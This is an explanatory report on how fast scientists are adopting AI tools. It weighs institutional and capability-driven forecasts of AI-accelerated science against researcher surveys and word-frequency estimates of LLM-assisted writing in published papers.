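# How fast scientists are adopting AI tools, and what that says about the pace of AI-accelerated science

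## What is the dispute about, and why look at working scientists?

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to write and edit papers, program, analyse data and predict results they would otherwise have to measure. Forecasters disagree about how much and how soon this will speed up science. Some make capability-driven forecasts, in which the pace of AI's effects depends mainly on how capable AI systems become. Others hold an institutional account, in which the pace depends more on how people and organisations change than on capability. How quickly scientists adopt the tools, and how their work changes when they do, is relevant to both views.

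Scientists use different kinds of AI tools. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose system that reads and writes text and code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. A chemist might use one to edit the English of an abstract or write the script that plots her data. A specialised AI model does one scientific job. For example, AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An agent uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, instead of answering one request at a time. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers rejected.

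### The institutional account

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative too. But they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They offer this as their median outcome, without attaching probabilities.

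The estimate is based on a sequence of four stages between a new method and a changed society. In the slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference, each stage has its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods, such as language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) |
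| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products and applications | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably | Uplift studies (how much better people work with the product) |
| Adoption | A person, team or organisation decides to use a product | Users have to learn what it is good for | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Adoption spreads and working practices adapt | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

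Passing a benchmark such as the bar exam does not make a model a product that a law firm can rely on, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Once such a product exists, its users need time to fit it into their work, and organisations need longer to adapt. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners had to redesign the plant around the new motors before they gained much from them. Changes that many parties must make together are the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), for example, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

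Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage of the essay quoted by the newsletter The Deep View, observe that insurers and courts still predict risk with decades-old statistical techniques, partly because testers find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will behave in use. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, whose developers must wait for data on failures on real roads before they can correct them, and the public may not want to be the test subjects.

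A better model therefore does not by itself bring the effects much closer. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow and gradual effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. They also argue that bottlenecks, the steps that stay slow, limit the gain from speeding up the others. Earlier software has already sped up much of what AI now speeds up. The remaining steps are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints, which better model design can't remove. They concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

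In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in a piece announcing a new research organisation. They now put more weight on how fast the technology is moving. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still hold that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They place themselves between technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and defenders of existing institutions, who want AI to fit in with the way things are now. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. They complain that many people stop at that point instead of asking how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulation.

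### Capability-driven forecasts

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also starts from medicine and worries about clinical trials, but his timetable is very different. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that "powerful AI" would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, counted from when such a system exists. His definition, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, requires a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

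The argument relies on the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps only where intelligence is scarce. Amodei thinks it often is in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living systems, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on lengthy trial and error. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, and ten times the usual pace for 5 to 10 years would produce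 50 to 100 years of progress.

Amodei does not expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because cell cultures take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He worries less than most people do about clinical trials, because he attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work and so need huge studies to show any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He also thinks AI will, over time, help people get around the remaining obstacles, for example by developing better animal and cell models.

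Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new methods. He explicitly excludes a tool that only analyses data, and he cites AlphaFold, a narrow tool in a narrow domain, only as a proof of principle. His forecast therefore depends on scientists, or whoever runs the laboratories, handing over nearly the whole research process. He allowed for some delay in this handover in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described one fast exponential for capability and a second, downstream of it, for diffusion, which he called fast "but not infinitely fast".

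In *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI transforming AI research first and other work afterwards. They measure acceleration by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building AI as distinct from more computing hardware. In early 2026, AI assistants make that progress 50% faster. In January 2027, they can triple its pace. By March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The gain is only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit the pace. Since algorithms have historically supplied about half of AI progress and hardware the rest, Kokotajlo and colleagues count the fourfold gain as roughly a doubling of the overall rate. In September, 300,000 copies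 of a better system, running at about fifty times human thinking speed, raise the gain to fiftyfold. By then, the main shortage is computing power for experiments.

*AI 2027* also includes bottlenecks and slow adoption. The US Department of Defense starts using OpenBrain's systems in late 2026, and its procurement rules delay the work. This hardly matters to the plot, because the acceleration takes place inside one company that needs few outsiders to change what they do. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two accounts, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges from a research laboratory in relative isolation, while for Narayanan and Kapoor progress comes from repeated feedback between research and use in the world.

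The scenario was always faster than its makers' central estimate. Scott Alexander, one of them, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast case. By November 2025, three of the team had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They gave those dates in a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which both camps agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until such systems arrive. The forecasts have since shifted back towards earlier dates. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later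 update, the project judged that events were running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

### Why scientists are an informative case

Several of the usual reasons for slow adoption apply only weakly to scientists. They are highly trained, and many of them program. They can start using a new chatbot model on the day it comes out, and some of them build the specialised models themselves. They also compete for priority, grants and jobs, which gives them a strong reason to adopt faster ways of working and to copy rivals who find them. In the interview with Patel, Amodei remarked that individual developers and start-ups adopt new AI products many months before large enterprises, which must first complete legal, security and compliance checks. A researcher choosing how to draft a paper or write an analysis script is often in a similar position to the individual developer.

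Scientists cannot, however, change science on their own. They depend on journals to publish their work, other scientists to review it, funders who award money in rounds, and experiments that cannot be hurried. Medical researchers also need ethics committees and regulators. One scientist can adopt a tool quickly, but changing research practice is slow because many people have to agree. If the institutional account is right, scientists' personal use of AI should spread well before it changes how research works or what it finds. If the capability-driven forecasts are right, scientists should hand over more and more of their research to AI as the systems improve, and results should follow without a long delay.

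Scientists may not use AI for a task because of habit or rules, or because the systems do it badly. Patel pressed Amodei on this, suggesting that people blame diffusion when the model cannot do the job. Most studies of scientists also cover universities and published papers, whereas the acceleration in *AI 2027* happens among the staff of an AI company. Evidence about ordinary researchers therefore bears more directly on Amodei's forecast for biology than on that scenario.

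### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI in science tend to conflate four things. Breadth of use is the share of scientists who use AI at all. Depth of use is how much of a scientist's work involves AI, and how much of a task the scientist hands over. The effect on output is the change in the countable work scientists produce, such as papers or software. The effect on discovery is the change in how fast people learn things that are new, true and important.

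Many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it enters only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming AI raises people's output by a quarter in the hours when they use it. What they use it for also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey in which a majority of American doctors reported using AI, and note that this includes transcribing dictated notes; about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

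More output also doesn't have to mean more discovery. If every laboratory writes grant applications twice as fast, funders receive more applications but have the same money to give. Narayanan and Kapoor name scientific research as a field so competitive that productivity gains can feed this kind of arms race, with little benefit to society.

A specialised model can have a large effect with few users, since a few specialists may run it while thousands of other scientists build on its results. Counting users would miss most of that effect. Counting papers could also mislead if Amodei is right that about one discovery a year drives half the progress in biology. The number of papers could double without any change in the rate of such discoveries, or stay level while that rate rose tenfold.

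## How many scientists say they use AI?

Surveys since 2024 have found that anywhere from under 10% to 85% of scientists use AI. Some of that range reflects growth, and much of the rest arises because the surveys count different tools, kinds of work and amounts of use. Nearly all of them measure how widely scientists use AI, but only a few measure how often.

### The main surveys

Academic publishers, who can reach many authors, run most of the big surveys. Wiley ran its first in 2024, and infoDOCKET's *How are researchers using AI* (2025) reproduces part of *Nature*'s account of it. Wiley announced its second in a press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Elsevier's latest figures are in *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). Oxford University Press (OUP) has surveyed researchers twice, with results in Library Learning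 Space (2024) and Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl describe Springer Nature's survey with TBI Communications in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (2026).

Organisations outside publishing ran two more surveys. *Generative AI Adoption Among Biomedical Researchers* (2024), from the American research organisation Ithaka S+R, surveyed academic biomedical researchers. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, surveyed scientists at Russian universities and institutes. The newspaper Российская газета reported the main results in *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* ("About 85% of scientists use artificial intelligence in their work", 2026).

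| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaka S+R | 2024 | Academic biomedical researchers | Generative AI in their research | About 60% ever, 40% currently, under 10% regularly |
| OUP, first survey | Published May 2024 | 2,345 | Any AI tool in their own research | 76% |
| Wiley, first survey | April and August 2024 | 4,946 (the 45% is from the first 1,043) | Research and publication tasks; any use | 45%; 57% |
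| Wiley, second survey | August 2025 | 2,430 | Research and publication tasks; any use | 62%; 84% |
| Elsevier | August–September 2025 | 3,234 | AI tools for work | 58% (37% in 2024) |
| Springer Nature | 2025 | 1,017 | "Frequently or occasionally" in research or publishing | 69% |
| HSE | Published July 2026 | About 1,200 in Russia | AI in their work | 85% |
| OUP, second survey | Published September 2026 | 2,201 | AI tools in academic research, at least rarely | 85% in science, technology and medicine; 82% in social sciences; 65% in arts and humanities |

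OUP asked in 2026, "How often do you use AI tools in your academic research?" The other entries follow surveyors' or reporters' descriptions of the questions, and these descriptions are not always consistent. Elsevier wrote in its press release that 58% of researchers "now use" AI tools in their work, but in the report itself, which a Chinese site reposted as *科研之信* (2025), the same 58% "have used" them. The second wording would include a researcher who tried ChatGPT once and then stopped.

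Sources also differ on Elsevier's earlier figure. Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, puts it at 34%. Elsevier gives 37% in its report, its press release and a later article on its website, Evans's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (2026), so 37% is the better figure to use.

### Why the answers differ

In an Ithaka S+R survey, the share of biomedical researchers who used generative AI in their research depended heavily on what counted as use. Six in ten had used it at some point, four in ten were using it at the time, and fewer than one in ten used it regularly.

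In the Russian survey, about 84% of scientists use generative AI, and roughly 57% use it weekly and 29% daily. The weekly and daily figures are calculated from the newspaper's report that 68% use it at least once a week, including 35% who use it daily, and 32% use it a few times a month or less. Because the 68% and 32% add up to 100%, they must be shares of users, not of everyone surveyed. Deni Sugaipov, quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *A high level of AI usage does not necessarily indicate its effectiveness* (2026), called the 85% "a measure of reach, not effectiveness".

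Even so, weekly use has probably grown a lot. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* cites a 2023 Nature survey of postdocs, in which 31% used generative AI and 60% of those used it at least weekly, or about 19% of all the postdocs. The 57% figure for Russian scientists is far higher, but it covers all ages, while Nature surveyed postdocs around the world, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

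Surveys also define AI differently. OUP's 76% in 2024 covered any AI tool, including machine translation, which many researchers used before ChatGPT existed. Only 43% used chatbots, and 49% used machine translation. Two years later, Heaton reported in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) that 68% of OUP's respondents used chatbots on the open web, while 49% still used machine translation. Chatbots account for the growth, so a survey that counts all AI tools together would show much less of it. Reporters can blur the categories further. Times Higher Education's *Use of AI in research widespread but distrust still high* (2024) opens by saying that three-quarters of researchers "routinely" use AI, although OUP's 76% was the share who used some form of AI tool.

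In these surveys, AI mostly means language models. Wiley found in 2025 that 80% of researchers used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and 25% used AI research assistants. On average, only 11% had heard of each specialised research tool in the survey. Fewer scientists use specialised AI models. The Moscow news agency Агентство «Москва» reported in *ВШЭ* that almost a third of the Russian scientists used specialised AI, which HSE defined as models, methods or algorithms that the scientists had built or adapted themselves.

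The figures also depend on which uses of AI are counted. NordMedia Network's *Wiley Releases Comprehensive AI Guidelines after Global Survey Findings* reports that the share of Wiley's respondents using AI in "any aspect of their work" rose from 57% to 84%, while the share using it for specific research or publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. In Wiley's first survey, 81% of the 1,043 early respondents had used ChatGPT for some personal or professional purpose. According to an online summary of Elsevier's report, *Researcher of the Future*, 84% of researchers had used AI tools at all, and 58% had used them for work. Elsevier's 84%, unlike Wiley's, therefore includes people who use AI only outside work.

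Fewer scientists report using AI when surveys ask about a specific task. In 2025, Nature asked 5,000 researchers about using AI to prepare manuscripts. According to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025), "relatively few" did so, although most thought it acceptable.

### Who answers the questionnaire

Elsevier invited people by email and weighted the answers by region. This can correct for having too many respondents from one part of the world, but not for having too many AI enthusiasts within each part. People who use AI every day may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it than colleagues who never think about it, which would raise the reported share of scientists using AI. Determined opponents may also be keen to answer, which could reduce that bias or even reverse it.

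Some survey organizers attract a particular audience. Springer Nature's survey included questions about an "AI-integrated journal", and the company later launched one. Research Solutions, which sells research software, surveyed just over 400 professionals for a 2026 report and found that 58% used AI daily or several times a day (Library Learning Space, 2026). That is twice the daily share in the Russian survey. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, describes a Google survey of over 600 scientists in which nearly half used some form of AI every day.

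A few academic studies start from a list of known researchers instead. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) listed everyone who had published in 50 sociology journals over five years, then contacted a random sample plus everyone who had written a "computational" article. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) found published authors through Semantic Scholar, an online index of research. This lets surveyors know whom they invited and check whether some groups replied more than others, though they still can't make anyone reply.

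### Differences between fields, countries and career stages

OUP's second survey shows the clearest differences between fields, because it asked everyone the same question and gave four possible answers.

| Answer | Science, technology and medicine | Social sciences | Arts and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently | 35% | 36% | 18% |
| Sometimes | 32% | 29% | 23% |
| Rarely | 19% | 18% | 23% |
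| Never | 15% | 18% | 35% |

Social scientists are about as likely as natural scientists to be frequent users, and humanities scholars are half as likely. In the Russian survey, 89% of social scientists use AI, compared with 84 to 87% of researchers in the technical, medical and natural sciences and 76 to 77% in the humanities and agricultural sciences. These gaps are small, but the gaps in particular uses can be very wide. About 32% of Russian natural scientists and engineers use generative AI for code, compared with 4% of humanities scholars. Trivedi and colleagues found that mathematicians were more likely than others to say they did not plan to use AI. Fisch's *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* (2026) reports on a large German survey that also found major differences in how researchers use AI.

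In Elsevier's survey, 69% of Chinese researchers had used AI for work, the highest share of any country and 11 points above the global figure. The gap in opinion was wider, with 60% of them thinking AI could improve the quality of their work, against 22% in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom. According to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*, researchers in China and Germany were the most open to AI in Wiley's first survey. HSE and Elsevier asked different questions, so Russia's 85% and China's 69% can't be used to rank the two countries.

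Younger researchers use AI more, though not by a wide margin. In Russia, about 90% of scientists aged 44 or under use it, compared with 83 to 86% of those aged 45 to 69 and 71% of those aged 70 and over. OUP also found early-career researchers somewhat more likely to use AI than senior ones. Springer Nature found that 87% of PhD students and 82% of early-career academics would follow, recommend or submit to an AI-integrated journal, but this doesn't measure how many use AI themselves.

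Employers make some difference too. IT Brief UK's *One in three corporate researchers have yet to use AI tools* (2025) reported that about two-thirds of corporate researchers in Elsevier's survey had used AI tools for work. That is slightly higher than the 58% for all researchers. Corporate researchers may have easier access to the tools. In Wiley's second survey, 58% of them had AI tools from their organisation, compared with 40% of researchers overall. In the same survey, 70% of researchers used a free tool, including some who had access to a paid one.

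### How fast is use growing?

Wiley's figure for research and publication tasks rose by 17 percentage points between its two surveys. Adding 17 points each time would soon take the figure past 100%, so it makes more sense to work with odds, the share who use AI divided by the share who don't. If the odds grow by the same factor each year, the share who use AI follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Economists often fit this kind of curve to the spread of a new technology.

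Wiley's share of scientists who say they use AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. The odds therefore about doubled, from 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, to 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. If they doubled again, they would reach 3.25, which is a share of 3.25 / 4.25, or about 76%. The same calculation works for the other pairs of figures.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in odds | After the same growth again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
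| Wiley, research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% | 2.0 times | 76% |
| Wiley, any aspect of work | 57% | 84% | 4.0 times | 95% |
| Elsevier, used for work | 37% | 58% | 2.4 times | 76% |

If Elsevier's earlier figure had been 34%, the last entry would be 79%. The choice between Wiley's two measures matters much more. After another round of growth, three-quarters of researchers would be using AI by one measure and nearly all by the other.

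The 76% projection also assumes that Wiley's surveys were one year apart. Wiley collected its 2024 data in April and August, and the 45% comes from the first wave. If that was the April wave, the second survey came 16 months later. The odds then grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the projection for August 2026 falls to 73%.

The best test of the projection would be a third Wiley survey with the same question, but other surveys published in 2026 provide a rough check. HSE's 85% is above the projected 76%, and OUP's 68% for chatbots is below it. OUP's question about academic research is the closest to Wiley's narrower measure. Among researchers in science, technology and medicine, 85% said they used AI at least rarely, but only 67% said they used it sometimes or frequently. These results vary so much that they fit 70% or 80% as well as they fit 76%.

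OUP's two surveys suggest somewhat slower growth. Chatbot use rose from 43% to 68% in a little over two years, so the odds of use multiplied by about 1.6 each year. At that rate, Wiley's 62% would become 72% after a year. The later OUP survey asked about chatbots "on the open web" rather than chatbots in general, so it may have missed some people who use a chatbot provided by their university.

The S-shaped curve also assumes that everyone will eventually use AI. Only 49% of the Russian scientists who did not yet use AI wanted to start. If all of them started and nobody else did, use in Russia would level off at about 92%. Of those who did not use generative AI, 55% saw no need for it.

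A change in who answers can distort these calculations more than any of this. Suppose that AI users are one and a half times as likely as non-users to reply to a survey. The odds of AI use in the results will then be one and a half times the true odds. If this bias is the same in both surveys, the reported shares are too high but the growth factor is right. If the bias changes, the growth factor is wrong. For example, if Wiley's 2024 sample was unbiased but users were one and a half times as likely as non-users to reply in 2025, the true share in 2025 would be 52%. The odds would have grown by a third instead of doubling, and the projection for the following year would be 59%.

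Chance alone can't explain Wiley's rise, because random error at these sample sizes is only about three points in 2024 and two in 2025. But the two samples contain different people, and nobody has shown that they are alike. Elsevier's comparison has the same weakness. Its earlier study, *The Insights 2024*, covered researchers and clinicians in 123 countries, while the later one covered researchers and research leaders in 113. If the 37% comes from the researchers in the earlier study, as seems likely, some of the increase to 58% may come from the change of sample. Since three publishers found growth, it is hard to doubt that use rose substantially, but the exact rate is much less certain.

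### Growing use and low trust

Wiley's respondents became less impressed with AI as more of them used it. In 2024, they thought AI did better than people at more than half of the tasks Wiley listed. In 2025, they thought so for less than a third, even though the models had improved. The share worried about errors and invented facts rose from 51% to 64%. Wiley attributes the change to experience replacing hype, but the newer users may instead have been more sceptical people who had held back at first. In either case, many researchers took up AI without thinking it better than people at most tasks, and 85% said it had made them more efficient.

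OUP found the same mixture in 2026. Heaton reports that 64% of researchers considered AI beneficial to their research, but only 20% trusted its output and 80% always cross-checked it. Checking takes time, which reduces the gain from handing over a task. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), based on a survey of 4,003 American researchers in late 2025, describes "deep divisions" over AI. SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) belongs to a series of polls that began in 2023, but these track experts' opinions of AI, so they can't replace a yearly measure of use. In 2026, SciPinion asked for the first time whether respondents' views came mainly from their own experience or from what they had heard and read.

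People may also use AI more than they admit. In OUP's survey, 44% worried that disclosing their use would make others think less of their work. Only 36% kept a record of their use, so many of the others would have to answer detailed questions from memory. One respondent who was unsure what to disclose wrote of making sure that the AI use was "undetectable". A third of Springer Nature's respondents had never disclosed their use when submitting or publishing a paper. Surveys probably miss fewer users than journals do, because answering an anonymous questionnaire is less risky than declaring AI use to a journal.

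## How much AI-assisted writing appears in published papers?

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 contained traces of a language model in their wording. Estimates like this are based on the text of the papers, so they don't depend on who answers a questionnaire or what people remember. However, they require an assumption about how scientists would have written without AI, which gets harder to defend each year.

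### The mixture model

Language models overuse certain words. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of the abstracts that people write on their own and in 6% of those that a model has edited. If 2% of this year's abstracts contain the word, they must be a mixture of the two kinds. With α for the model-edited share,

2% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 6%

so α = (2 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 20%.

The word is poor evidence that any one abstract was edited with AI. Out of 1,000 abstracts, 12 of the 200 edited with AI would contain the word, and so would 8 of the 800 written without it. Treating the word as proof of AI editing would therefore be wrong for 8 of the 20 abstracts that contain it.

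Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used the whole vocabulary instead of one word. Their method has four steps:

1. Count how often each word turns up in sentences from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.
2. Make a comparison sample of model-written text and count its words too. The team had a language model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. This keeps the content about the same and changes the style.
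3. For each sentence x in the new papers, calculate how probable its combination of words would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a model had, Q(x).
4. Find the α that makes all the observed sentences together most probable, which is the α with the highest total of log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)].

The last step is a maximum likelihood estimate. With only one word in the vocabulary, it gives the same 20% as the example. To test the method, the team mixed known amounts of model-written text, from 0 to 25%, into papers from 2022. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

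They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, drawn from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and 15 Nature portfolio journals.

| Papers | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
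| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so the figures for that month are false positives. Subtracting them leaves an AI-assisted share of about 20% in computer science abstracts and 5% in mathematics abstracts.

These figures are shares of sentences, so 20% could mean that a model rewrote a fifth of the papers completely or a fifth of the sentences in every paper. The method also detects mostly heavy rewriting. When the team had a model proofread human-written abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point.

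The result also depends on how the researchers generate their sample of model-written text. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture-model studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%. They attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for such a sample by borrowing the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The researchers used 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to calculate how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if its 2021–2022 trend had continued. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing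 "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Vocabulary also changes when scientists take up new subjects. The team found 190 words that were used much more often than expected in 2021, at the height of research on COVID-19. Nearly all of them were about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and nearly all were style words. A new research topic would not explain why words like "intricate" became more common across thousands of unrelated papers.

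The excess gives a lower bound on the use of language models. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and language models caused the increase, scientists must have used them to edit at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is probably much higher, because some edited abstracts don't contain the word and others would have contained it anyway. In the earlier example, the word's frequency rose by only one percentage point, although 20% of abstracts had been edited.

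Combining words raises the lower bound. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 13.6% when they counted abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words, and 13.4% with a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and suggested that the true figure might be above 30%.

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, found a higher lower bound on the share of AI-edited texts. If p is the expected share of texts containing a word and q is the observed share, the simple bound is q − p. But a fraction p of the edited texts would have contained the word without editing, so even if every edited text contained it, the edited share would have to be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, p was 33% and q was 50%, which raises the bound from 17% to 0.17 / 0.67, or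 25%.

With a large enough set of words, nearly every edited text will contain at least one, so the bound comes close to the true share. In simulations, the team estimated this share to within two percentage points. However, they assumed that the word frequencies in human writing were known, and nobody has been able to observe those since 2022.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to 1.2 million full texts. They also cite a study by Kyle Siler, who compared the density of marker words in papers from four publishers before and after ChatGPT's release. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted occurrences of 38 marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers from arXiv, adjusting for paper length.

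| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues, biomedical full texts | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Siler, full texts from four publishers | 36% | 57% | – |
| Saad and Ting, astronomy full texts | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |

Between 2024 and 2025, the odds that a paper showed traces of AI use grew by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, depending on the study. In the Wiley and Elsevier surveys, the odds that a respondent used AI grew by a factor of 2.0 to 4.0. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so their similar results are good evidence that use grew rapidly. Papers take months to appear in journals, so their text reflects how scientists were writing some time earlier.

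The 89% may be too high. Saad and Ting tried the same kind of calculation on astronomy papers, using words that AI use should not make more common, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". It should have found no AI use, but it gave 51% because astronomy papers have become longer. Their median length rose from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

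Passages of fixed length are safer evidence, though biomedical papers may not have grown in the same way. Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on random 255-word passages. For December 2025, they estimated that 67% of passages from abstracts, 68% from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections were AI-edited. A paper counts as AI-edited if its abstract is, so about two-thirds is a more cautious figure than 89%.

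Saad and Ting's estimate depends heavily on how often people would have used their marker words without AI. Those words were already becoming more common before 2020. If that trend continued, AI models assisted with 54% of astronomy papers in 2025; if it stopped in 2020, the figure is 80%. The lowest estimate from any version of their analysis was 36%.

Even when measured accurately, the share of papers with AI-assisted text can exceed the share of scientists who use AI to write, because most papers have several authors and only one of them needs to run the text through a chatbot. If each of three coauthors independently has a 50% chance of doing so, 87.5% of such papers will have gone through a chatbot, although only half of the writers use one.

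Many authors seem to use a model for parts of a paper and leave other parts alone, so a high share of AI-assisted papers does not mean that models write most of the text. In December 2025, an estimated 40% or so of 255-word passages taken from anywhere in a biomedical paper were AI-assisted, less than half the figure for whole papers. The passage estimate is probably too low, because short technical passages offer few chances to use the words that models overuse.

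### Differences between fields and countries

Liang and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing was much more common in computer science than in mathematics, but counts of marker words can rank the fields differently. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 terms, such as "delve" and "underscore", in six databases from 2015 to 2024. They found that use of these terms grew much faster in science and engineering than in the social sciences and humanities. In mathematics, for example, the share of papers with "underscore" in the title, abstract or keywords grew by 3,300% in two years.

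That growth started from almost nothing. Only 1.26% of mathematics papers used the word in 2024, compared with 3.84% in environmental science and about 3.5% in the social sciences. The increase in percentage points was about three times as large in environmental science as in mathematics, so ranking fields by growth rate alone would be misleading.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, looked for 80 LLM-associated terms in 1.25 million articles from the open-access publisher MDPI. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing a given term rose by an average of 12 percentage points in the journal *Information* and 2 points in *Universe*, a physics journal. Increases in life science journals were mostly smaller than those in social science, environmental science and electronics journals. Thelwall and Kousha suggest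 that formulas and dense terminology may make LLMs less useful for physics papers. Physics papers also contain less ordinary prose in which the terms could appear.

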